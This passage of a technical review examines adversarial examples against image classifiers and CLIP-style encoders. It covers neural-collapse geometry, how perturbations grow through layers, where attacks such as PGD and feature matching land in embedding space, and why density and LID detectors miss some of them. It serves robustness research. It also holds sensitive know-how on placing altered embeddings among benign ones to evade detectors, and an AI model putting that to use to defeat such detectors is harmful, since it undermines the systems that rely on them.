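Exact collapse makes it possible to work out the smallest move that changes the answer. Take ten classes and choose the unit of length so that every class mean is 1 from the centre. The distance between two means is then

√(1 + 1 + 2/9) = √2.22 ≈ 1.49

The network picks the class with the nearest mean, so the boundary between two classes is the plane halfway between their means. A truck embedding that starts exactly at the truck mean has to move at least 0.745, about three quarters of the length of a class mean, before the network gives another answer. This minimum is 1 with two classes and falls to about 0.71 with very many.

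In pixel space, an adversarial change is only a few per cent of the image's norm. A CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 28. Shamir and colleagues needed an average distance of 0.3 to fool an ordinary classifier, which is 1% of that norm. The L2 budget of 0.5 is 2%, and changing every value by 8/255 is 6%.

These percentages overstate the contrast a little because distances are measured from pure black for the image but from the centre of the data for the embedding. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random images are typically about 20 apart. A perturbation of 0.3 covers about one sixty-fifth of that distance. To fool an exactly collapsed network, the same perturbation would have to move the embedding half the distance between two class means. The encoder would therefore need to be about 33 times as steep in the direction of the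 attack as it is on average between two images of different classes.

Because raw distances in embedding space depend on the embedding's scale, the class-mean length serves as the unit here.

The 0.745 applies to images whose embeddings start at their class mean. A new image's embedding may start much closer to the boundary and have to move only a short distance to cross it. The 0.745 is also a minimum. In targeted attacks on training images, Su and colleagues found that embeddings moved nearly all the way to the target's class mean.

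Papyan and colleagues expected the wide spacing to make networks more robust. They tested this with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction, and divided the size of that change by the norm of the image. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 across 21 combinations of dataset and network. The mean rise was 0.245, so a few combinations account for most of the average gain. Su and colleagues also trained their networks well past the first epoch without training errors, and standard PGD attacks could still reduce accuracy to 0%.

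Classes can be maximally spaced in embedding space and still be easy to attack in pixel space. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor K, an attacker has to move the pixels by at least 0.745/K. Neural collapse fixes the 0.745 but places no limit on K.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

For a small perturbation δ, the movement of the embedding is approximately linear:

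f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each number in the embedding. For a CIFAR-10 network with a 64-number embedding, J has 64 rows and 3,072 columns. J is the product of the layers' Jacobians, J_L ⋯ J₂J₁.

This matrix has 64 perpendicular singular directions in pixel space, with stretching factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₆₄. A change of length r along the i-th direction moves the embedding by σᵢr. To a first approximation, a small change along any of the remaining 3,008 perpendicular directions doesn't move the embedding.

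Random noise spreads its length evenly over all 3,072 directions, so most of it has no effect. Noise of length r typically moves the embedding by

r · √((σ₁² + … + σ₆₄²) / 3,072)

Even if all 64 factors were equal, this would be about 7 times less than a change of the same length along the most sensitive direction. If only nine directions mattered, as many as exact collapse uses for ten classes, the factor would be about 18. If there were only one, it would be 55, the same factor by which an aligned change beats a random one on a linear classifier. (With a wider embedding of 512 numbers, the guaranteed factor is only 2.4, so the argument then depends on a few directions being much more sensitive than the rest.)

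An attacker wants the embedding to cross a particular boundary, which is not quite the same as moving it as far as possible. To go from class s to class t, the best small L2 perturbation points along the gradient of the logit difference, Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), where J is the Jacobian of the embedding with respect to the pixels and w_s and w_t are the last-layer weight vectors of the two classes. Backpropagation computes this gradient by passing w_t − w_s back through the layers to the pixels.

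Going backwards through all the layers matters because the stretching compounds. If each of 20 layers stretches the perturbation by 20% relative to the signal, the total stretch is a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A random perturbation that grows in one layer may well point in an insensitive direction in the next. The gradient depends on every layer, so a perturbation that follows it can keep growing.

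The linear approximation holds only close to the original image, because hidden units switch on and off as the pixels change. A perturbation that moves the embedding by three quarters of a class-mean length may well take the image outside the region where J describes the network accurately. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step to account for this.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*, measured the growth in GoogLeNet on images from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared the activations P of each layer on the original image with the activations P′ on the altered one, using the relative distance

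‖P − P′‖ / ‖P‖

Dividing by ‖P‖ removes any growth in the distance that comes only from a layer making all its values larger. For all three attacks tested (FGSM, iterative FGSM and DeepFool), the distance was small in the early layers and increased with depth. A second measure, which compared how activity was distributed over the channels of each layer, showed the same pattern.

Some growth in the difference is unavoidable, because the two images start out nearly identical and must end up with different answers. The measurements show that the difference builds up gradually instead of appearing all at once near the output. Chen and colleagues didn't measure random noise. They relied on an earlier finding by Liao that the relative difference for noise stays about the same from layer to layer.

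Similarly, when Su and colleagues assigned each adversarial image to the class with the nearest mean, they got many of the true classes right in the early layers but not in the later ones.

### Do features interfere because they share dimensions?

The Jacobian measures how steep a network is but doesn't explain why. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "has wheels", which the layer represents as a direction. A space with 100 dimensions has only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more than 100 features in it, some of their directions must overlap.

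Suppose that feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and strength a_i. Reading feature j from the embedding then gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features and represents interference. On ordinary images only a few features are active at once, so interference is small, and a network can suppress it by ignoring weak signals. An attacker can instead change many features slightly, each in the direction that adds to the total.

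Suppose a feature shares 100 dimensions with 400 others, each overlapping it by 0.1 or −0.1. If five of the others are active at full strength, with random signs, they typically shift the feature's reading by about 0.22. An attacker who can change all the strengths by a total L2 length of r can shift it by up to r · √(1 + 400 × 0.01), or about 2.2r. Without overlap, the shift would be at most r.

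Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models represent more features when each one is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were. They attacked each model with input changes of 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

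*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a toy classifier. Its input consists of pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the true class can be recalculated after any attack. The network has to pass all the evidence through m numbers. In this classifier, the formula for the best attack depends on the overlaps between classes. When m was a third of k, PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction the formula predicts, compared with zero for random directions.

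In toy models with two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When there were as many hidden dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the true class. The toy models may also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred from one network to another, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

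In real networks the features are unknown, which makes the hypothesis much harder to test. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the final layer, where each class has a known direction w_c. They trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer of m numbers before the class scores. For each successful attack, they tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each of the other classes. They excluded the original class and the class the network chose after the attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 but only 0.16 with m = 10.

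They also trained transformers without a narrow layer, whose embeddings had 384 numbers. As they increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in the embeddings fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If the ten classes had collapsed exactly, there would be nine components.

However, the correlation concerns the pattern of the attacks, not how easily they succeed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that these transformers had low adversarial robustness, which stayed roughly constant across bottleneck widths. Networks whose classes hardly interfered were therefore about as easy to fool as those whose classes interfered a lot.

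Neural collapse supports the same conclusion. In the exact arrangement for ten classes, the directions of any two classes have a cosine of −1/9. Moving an embedding from the truck mean towards the automobile mean therefore leaves the other eight logits unchanged. An attacker has no interference between the remaining classes to exploit, so if superposition makes such a network vulnerable, it must do so in earlier layers.

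The evidence from inside real networks is indirect and partly contradictory. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. The activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks were easier to reconstruct, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better reconstruction.

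In the last stage of a ResNet18, PGD images activated 351 of these features, compared with 128 for FGSM images and 126 for ordinary images. The increase under PGD fits the idea that attackers exploit interference, but it could also occur because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images and describes unfamiliar activations poorly.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activity and then the effective number of features:

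F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F equals the number of features if all are equally active and is smaller if a few dominate. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce F. Adversarial training reduced F for difficult tasks or small networks, but increased it for easy tasks in large networks while still improving robustness. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis, though their count depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features.

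Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The toy models support the claim that it is sufficient, at least where a network has too few dimensions for its task. How much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers is still unknown, because nobody has found a way to change it in a real network without changing anything else.

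### The two spaces side by side

The figures for pixel space are for CIFAR-10, and those for exact collapse assume ten classes.

| | Pixel space | Last-layer embedding space |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 3,072 values, though real images vary mainly in about 10 to 20 directions | Usually tens to hundreds of values, with only nine directions in use under exact collapse |
| Meaning of distance | How much the colour values differ, whatever the picture shows | How much the evidence for the classes differs, measured against the length of the class means |
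| Spread of benign data | Images of one class vary widely and lie among those of other classes | Training images gather tightly around their class means, new images much more loosely |
| Size of the adversarial move | About 0.3 to 1.74, or 1% to 6% of the image's norm | At least 0.745 class-mean lengths under exact collapse, possibly less for new images |
| Information kept | The whole picture and the whole perturbation, mixed together | Mainly what separates the classes, with other detail weakened or lost |

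## Where do adversarial examples land among benign embeddings?

To fool an image classifier, an attacker has to move an image's embedding across a class boundary, but the embedding could end up almost anywhere on the other side. Some adversarial examples land in empty parts of embedding space and others land among benign embeddings, depending mostly on what the attacker optimises. A defender could flag altered truck images in an empty region by their distance from benign embeddings, but distance would be little help if the images landed among benign automobiles.

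### PGD moves embeddings towards the mean of a wrong class

Su and colleagues trained a standard VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for the training embeddings to collapse. They attacked the training images with untargeted PGD at 8/255 and measured neural collapse again on the altered images. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which has about the same L2 norm as the largest PGD perturbation allowed.

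The noise made almost no difference, and the embeddings stayed clustered around equally spaced means. When Su and colleagues grouped the embeddings of PGD adversarial examples by true label, they found neither tight clusters nor equal spacing.

Much of the order returned when they grouped the same embeddings by the network's predicted label. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of images the network wrongly assigned to it and measured the angle between this average and the class's benign mean. They describe these angles as generally small, using 11.4 degrees as a yardstick, whereas two class means are 96.4 degrees apart. But the averages had different lengths. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

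A small angle between the average embedding and a class mean doesn't show that the individual embeddings are close to that mean. Suppose that images from the nine other classes contributed equally to the "automobile" group, and that every embedding stopped exactly on the boundary, halfway between its own class mean and the automobile mean. Each embedding would then be 48 degrees from the automobile mean, but their average would still point exactly at it, because the nine other means add up to a vector pointing in the opposite direction to the automobile mean.

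A targeted version of the experiment avoids this problem. Su and colleagues moved every image of class 1 to class 2, every image of class 2 to class 3, and so on cyclically, so the adversarial images in each target class all came from one original class. Every attack succeeded. The average embeddings of these groups were almost equally spaced and pointed in nearly the same directions as the benign class means. They would have been 48 degrees off if the embeddings had stopped halfway. On the straight line from the original class mean through the target mean, an average must lie 83% to 126% of the way to the target to be within 11.4 degrees of it.

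Su and colleagues say the embeddings land almost exactly on the target's class mean, but their measurements support this only for direction, not for length. The individual embeddings also remained scattered around their average. The images came from the training set, and benign embeddings of training images are more tightly clustered than those of new images.

### The attack's objective does not require this landing

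It may seem obvious that an image classified as an automobile should land near the automobile mean, but untargeted PGD only raises the loss for the true class y. In embedding space, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σ p_c (w_c − w_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Each wrong class pulls the embedding towards itself in proportion to its current probability.

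In a fully collapsed network, the nine wrong classes are equally probable for a truck embedding that lies exactly on the truck mean, so the loss rises fastest in the direction straight away from that mean. An embedding that kept moving this way would reach the point opposite the truck mean. The network would misclassify it there because "truck" would have the lowest logit, but the other nine classes would tie, and the embedding would be 83.6 degrees from each of their means. The loss at this point is even higher than at the automobile mean, because all nine wrong logits exceed the truck's by the full margin, while at the automobile mean only one does.

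The attacker could therefore do very well on this objective without moving the embedding near any class mean. Su and colleagues make the more general point that a successful attack has to turn the embedding away from the true class's weight vector but doesn't have to align it with another class's.

It probably aligns partly because the nine-way tie is unstable. Once "automobile" gets slightly ahead, its probability rises and its pull starts to dominate. Moving toward a single class also reaches the boundary sooner, after 0.745 class-mean lengths instead of the 1 needed when moving directly away from the truck mean. The encoder may also contribute, because training shaped it to send images to ten clusters, and perhaps few images of any kind have embeddings opposite the truck mean.

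PGD also keeps going after it crosses the decision boundary. A budget of 8/255 is far more than an attacker usually needs to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and the attacker can use the rest to push the embedding deeper into the wrong class's region.

### What the differing lengths leave for a detector

If adversarial embeddings point in nearly the same direction as benign ones, a detector that compares only directions has little to work with. It might still use length. Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (2023), point out that if embeddings lie on a sphere, a straight path from one to another runs through the inside of the sphere, so the embedding gets shorter on the way. The class means of a collapsed network also lie on a sphere. For a truck embedding that moves in a straight line towards the automobile mean and beyond, the geometry gives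 these values, in class-mean lengths:

| Share of the way covered | Length of the embedding | Angle to the automobile mean | Distance from the automobile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (on the boundary) | 0.67 | 48° | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 19° | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0° | 0 |
| 125% | 1.30 | 11° | 0.37 |
| 150% | 1.63 | 18° | 0.75 |

The embedding of an adversarial example can be too short or too long, so a rule such as "flag short embeddings" would catch only the short ones. A detector would need to flag embeddings whose length is outside the normal range for their class.

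Su and colleagues' figures don't make clear how well this would work, because they measured the lengths of averages, and averaging shortens scattered vectors. In the example with nine original classes, every embedding on the boundary has a length of 0.67, but their average has a length of 0.44. Benign embeddings of new images also vary in length.

### Do adversarial and benign clusters overlap?

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues looked at individual points instead of averages. They trained a network on MNIST so that its ten outputs, taken together as one point, fell near a fixed centre for each digit, and the nearest centre gave the predicted digit. For each digit, they took images of the other nine and changed their pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring the outputs as close as possible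 to that digit's centre.

Joe and colleagues displayed the results with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The adversarial points aimed at a digit came from nine different digits but formed one cluster, which overlapped the benign cluster of the predicted digit. The same overlap appeared in plots for an ordinary classifier and for networks with three existing detectors. They conclude that adversarial examples can't be detected by their distance from the centre while the clusters overlap, so they trained a network that keeps the clusters apart.

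In their first experiment, the adversarial examples landed near the centre because the attacker directly minimised the distance to it. This result shows what an attacker can achieve on MNIST with a large budget, but it is weaker evidence of where ordinary PGD images land.

Two clouds of points can also be the same distance from a centre without overlapping, for example when they lie on opposite sides of it. A detector that uses only distance can't tell them apart, but one that also uses direction could.

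We can't tell from the t-SNE plots which of these is the case. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is a scale chosen for point i. It normalises these weights, so adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves them unchanged. It then places pairs with large weights close together on the page. t-SNE would therefore draw the same picture whether squared distances were 1 within clusters and 2 between them, or 101 and 102, even though the clusters would barely exist in the second case.

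*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that neither the strength of clusters nor the extremity of outliers can be inferred from a t-SNE plot. In its experiments, t-SNE also reliably placed sizable groups of outliers inside existing clusters. Adversarial points that appear in the middle of a benign cluster may therefore be outliers in the original space, and a visible gap between two clusters may correspond to a very small one. The plots can suggest that adversarial points have moved towards the predicted class, but testing for overlap requires comparing distances or neighbours in the original space.

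Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured distances in this way. They altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming each one at ten unlikely classes in turn, with an attack that had to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. They worked with the last convolutional layer, which in AlexNet and VGG-16 comes somewhat before the embedding, and calculated two ratios:

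- **r₁:** the average distance from the adversarial image to benign images of its original class, divided by the average distance among those benign images.
- **r₂:** the average distance from the adversarial image to benign images of the target class, divided by the average distance between benign images of the two classes.

The average r₁ was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18, so the adversarial images had moved away from their original class, though only slightly in AlexNet. The average r₂ was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76, so they had moved towards the target class.

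These ratios show that the images approached the target class, but they don't show that the images landed among its benign members, whose r₂ would also usually be below 1. Other results suggest that many didn't get that far. ResNet-18 still ranked the true class among its top five for 20% of the adversarial images, and a density score could distinguish many adversarial images from benign ones.

Individual units also responded differently to adversarial images. One unit in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in benign photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to pictures of various other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to pictures of real birds.

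### Can the attacker choose the landing point?

In a feature-matching attack, the attacker alters an image to bring its embedding close to that of a chosen guide image. Sabour and colleagues found that the altered image nearly always receives the guide's label. They also measured how much of the original distance between the two embeddings remained after the attack. In CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the average was 32% with a perturbation limit of 5/255, 12% with 10/255 and 5% with 25/255.

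With pixel changes of up to 10/255, the altered image's embedding was often closer to the guide's than any benign image's was. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest benign neighbours, not counting the guide itself. For GoogLeNet, the figure was 87%.

They also tested whether the altered embeddings were unusual among their new neighbours. They fitted a local Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, centred it on the guide, and calculated the altered embedding's likelihood under it. In a second test, they compared the directions from each embedding to its neighbours. In both tests, the altered embeddings behaved like benign ones from the same neighbourhood. This is much stronger evidence of overlap than a t-SNE plot, because the tests used the original 4,096 dimensions.

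The attacker's control doesn't seem to come from anything the network learned about images. In a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the remaining distance at 10/255 was also 12%, and with ordinary random weights it was 26%. Local linearity doesn't explain the control either, because when Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the attack left at least 80% of the distance.

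But the attacker can choose the landing point only in a network they can compute with. On average, 54% of the altered images also fooled other networks, though those networks usually didn't give them the guide's label. The attack was also less reliable on small images. For some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. Near-perfect matching on ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee the same on CIFAR-10, which Su and colleagues used to measure where PGD images land.

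The target doesn't have to be the embedding of an image. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, allow any vector t. Their method repeatedly computes the gradient of

½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

with respect to the pixels and moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance. They tested it on VGG Face, a face-recognition network that distinguishes 2,622 people. As the target for each person, they used the average embedding of up to 50 photographs, in effect a class mean.

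The researchers took one photograph of each of twelve people, six of whom were in the dataset, and tried to make each photograph pass as every other person in the dataset, for a total of more than 31,000 attacks. A recognition system accepted an image if its embedding was close enough to the target's average embedding. The threshold let through only one in 1,000 ordinary mismatches. Every attack succeeded, whether the system measured Euclidean distance or angle. When the attacks had to change the complete classifier's prediction instead, about 98% succeeded.

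Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems that compare embeddings are easier to fool than the classifier. A detector that accepts every embedding within some radius of its class mean works much like these systems, so an attacker could use the same method against it. However, the attacks had no fixed perturbation budget and ran until they reached the threshold or had taken 500 steps. Most of the changes were hard to see, but the experiment doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded within a standard budget.

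### Attacks that only push the embedding away

Many systems now use general-purpose encoders such as CLIP or DINOv2. An attacker who doesn't know what task the encoder will be used for can still try to change an image so that its embedding moves as far as possible from the original embedding.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, did this by minimising the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images:

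cos(f(x′) − m, f(x) − m)

Some encoders place all images far from zero in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images could look similar unless the average embedding, m, is subtracted. The attack used 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The same altered image could mislead both a classifier and a program that outlines objects, since both relied on the same embedding.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) used a similar attack to make images look to CLIP as if they belonged to none of a task's classes. With a budget of 16/255, they reduced one model's accuracy on photographs of pets to 0.2%, while random noise of the same strength had little effect. For 98.7% of the altered photographs, the model's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold that 95% of benign photographs exceed. The attack moved the embeddings out of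 the benign clusters instead of into the cluster of a wrong class.

The t-SNE plots by Inkawhich and colleagues show adversarial points mixed with benign ones at 4/255 and in a separate cluster at 8/255. Such plots have limits, so the confidence scores are better evidence. Inkawhich and colleagues also used a program that describes a CLIP embedding in words. It described an altered picture of a train as a "bunch of luggage", but more often the subject stayed the same and the texture changed, as when pizzas turned into fractals.

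The cosine similarity between an embedding and itself is at its maximum of 1, so this attack starts at a point where the gradient is zero. Ghose and colleagues avoid this by first taking a few steps that shorten the embedding, then maximising its angle from the original. Their attack needs no labels or second image, and it worked on several standard ImageNet classifiers.

With CLIP, an attacker can also use a caption as the target. Inkawhich and colleagues started from images of random noise and moved their embeddings towards the caption of a chosen class. CLIP assigned all of them the intended label, with higher confidence than it gave nearly all real photographs. These images weren't strictly adversarial examples, since they didn't start as benign photographs, but they show that an embedding can match a class better than the embeddings of real members do.

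*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) test their defences for CLIP against attacks with three aims: moving an image's embedding away from the caption of the true class, towards the caption of a wrong class, or away from the original embedding.

### The reachable set

All these attacks search the same set of possible landing points. The reachable set of an image x consists of every embedding that an attacker can produce from it within the budget:

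R_ε(x) = { f(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ is a valid image }

The set of embeddings an attacker can reach depends on the image, the network, the norm and the budget, and it never shrinks as the budget increases. For a very small L2 budget ε, it is approximately an ellipsoid around f(x) with half-axes of length εσᵢ, where the σᵢ are the singular values of the network's Jacobian at x. At larger budgets, this approximation can be badly wrong. When Sabour and colleagues attacked a linear approximation of the network, at least 80% of the distance to the guide image's embedding remained. Their attack on the real network covered almost all of that distance.

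Nobody can list every embedding that adversarial examples can reach in a realistic network, so researchers use attacks to explore which ones are reachable. A successful attack proves that a point can be reached, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't be, because a better search might have succeeded. Some points may not be the embedding of any image. Ghose and colleagues note, for example, that there may be no image whose embedding has the same direction as the original but a shorter length.

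A defender needs to know where attacks can land, not only where most of them do. The reachable set of a truck image may contain a point in the middle of the benign automobiles that the network labels "automobile". If so, an attacker who finds that point can get past any detector that uses only the embedding, unless the detector also flags the benign images around it.

### Different attacks land in different places

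DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so they leave the embedding just across the boundary. In the collapsed ten-class network, if the embedding of a truck image moves by the shortest route across the boundary with automobile, it ends up about 0.745 from both class means. Few training embeddings lie there, although embeddings of new benign images can also fall between clusters.

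Sabour and colleagues compared their feature-matched images with images from an earlier attack that also sought a small change leading to a wrong label. The embeddings from the earlier attack weren't close to their nearest benign neighbours, and the local Gaussian model fitted them poorly. They also shared more active units with the source image. Of the units active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both, compared with 12% after feature matching.

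High-confidence attacks push embeddings further past the decision boundary. The automobile mean is 0.745 beyond the boundary with "truck". If the attacker sets κ to the lead that "automobile" has over "truck" for a typical automobile, the adversarial embedding has to go about as far past the boundary as the benign automobiles. A larger κ can push it beyond them. PGD with a large budget has a similar effect because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

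Feature matching can place an adversarial example's embedding next to that of a benign image the attacker chooses, at least in the ImageNet networks. An attack that only pushes the embedding away from its original position can leave it outside every benign cluster.

Attacks differ in how detectable they are even in an encoder the attacker never targeted. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked other image classifiers and passed the altered images through CLIP. The average CLIP embedding moved steadily in one direction as the perturbation budget grew, so they scored each image by its distance from the expected end of this path. The AUROC was 0.94 for FGSM and 0.89 for PGD, both at 8/255, but only 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.67 for DeepFool.

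Since these attacks weren't designed to fool CLIP, the shift probably reflects CLIP's sensitivity to the added noise more than a move into a wrong class. But a detector built around the region where FGSM images land missed many images from attacks that minimize the change to the image, so there is no single adversarial region in embedding space that a defender could mark off in advance.

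## How do detectors score a last-layer embedding, and what do they catch?

Adversarial embeddings do not occupy a single region, so most detectors model where benign embeddings lie and flag any input whose embedding fits poorly. The four best-known scores of this kind date from 2017 and 2018. They measure how densely training embeddings surround a new one, how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from it, how far it lies from a class mean relative to the usual spread around that mean, and whether its neighbours share its predicted label. The first results looked very good, but most came from tests against attackers unaware of the detector, and the scores did much worse on other networks and against stronger attacks.

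### Kernel density

If an attack pushes a truck's embedding into a part of the space that benign images rarely reach, few training embeddings will lie nearby. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, turned this idea into a score. They take the class t that the network predicts and average over the N_t training images x_i of that class:

K(x) = (1/N_t) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

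The detector flags x if K(x) is below a threshold. The bandwidth σ determines how close a training embedding must be to contribute much to K(x). An embedding contributes 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ, so the score depends mostly on the closest embeddings. The detector uses only the last hidden layer, where Feinman and colleagues expected the manifold of each class to have its simplest shape.

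Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of real images. Even if they do, the density score catches a truck altered to pass as an automobile only if its embedding ends up well away from those of real automobiles. They acknowledged that the score may fail when the altered image lands very close to the wrong class, so they added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on the same image, each time switching off a random half of the units in some layers (dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied.

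The two measures together reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.72 for FGSM and 0.92 for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Why an altered image can look more typical than its original

Density fell for 92.4% of the CIFAR-10 images that Feinman and colleagues altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the test, again without trying to fool the detector, the adversarial example had a higher density score than its original in 80% of cases. A detector that flags low density would therefore usually flag the original before the adversarial example. Reversing the rule wouldn't help much, because the detector would then flag the most typical benign images.

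Carlini and Wagner don't explain the result, but the formula suggests a reason. The score compares an image with training images of its predicted class, so the original is compared with trucks and the altered version with automobiles. Feinman and colleagues plotted both densities for a few MNIST digits at each step of the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. The density for the true class fell, the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. The attack was moving the embedding towards the dense middle of the wrong class. The original's score is often low enough to exceed easily, because the embeddings of new images scatter loosely around their class mean.

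This explanation is incomplete. Carlini and Wagner looked for the closest adversarial example to each image, and such an attack can stop just past the boundary, well short of the dense middle. We can't tell from the 80% figure alone whether the embeddings moved further than they had to or many of the originals started in sparse places.

The two experiments also differed in the attack and the network. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that changes few pixels by large amounts, with perturbations averaging 2.70 in L2 length. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which needed perturbations averaging only 0.169 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner's network was a ResNet with 91.5% accuracy, while Feinman and colleagues used a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy.

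On MNIST, the density score did detect Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack. They suggest that the score works there because it behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two embeddings can have equally dense neighbourhoods but differ in how their neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a benign and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours, with the same average distance and the same kernel density. The paper's score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), is 1.53 for the benign point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

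LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of evenly spread points inside it if the points lie on a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a plane. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

A point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. Another point with neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 has the same average distance, 2.5, but an LID of 8.5.

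Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial example lies slightly off the manifold of its class, so its neighbours come from several manifolds and together span more dimensions. But a gap between the point and its neighbours can also produce a high estimate, even when the neighbours span few dimensions. For example, the four neighbours at distances of 2.2 to 2.8 could all lie on one straight line if the point were 2.2 away from that line.

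The LID detector compares each input with a random batch of 100 benign training images. For CIFAR-10, it finds the 20 nearest images and calculates LID from their distances to the input. It repeats this at each of the 26 layers, and a logistic regression combines the results into one score. The detector therefore uses much more than the last-layer embedding, although LID separated adversarial from benign images only in the last few layers. The defender needs adversarial examples, benign images and images with random noise to train the regression.

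A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours have to come from at least two classes. We can see what this does in a collapsed ten-class network, where class means are 1.49 class-mean lengths apart. Suppose that embeddings within a class are about 0.1 apart:

| Position of the embedding | Distances to the 20 neighbours | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, at its own class mean | Ten at 0.1, ten at 1.49 | 0.7 |
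| Altered, just across the boundary | All between 0.7 and 0.8 | about 15 |
| Altered, at the mean of the wrong class | Ten at 0.1, ten at 1.49 | 0.7 |
| Altered, half as far again | Ten at 0.75, ten at 1.97 | 2.1 |

In this simplified network, LID easily catches attacks that stop at the boundary, and it also reacts to those that overshoot. It can't detect an embedding that lands at the wrong class mean.

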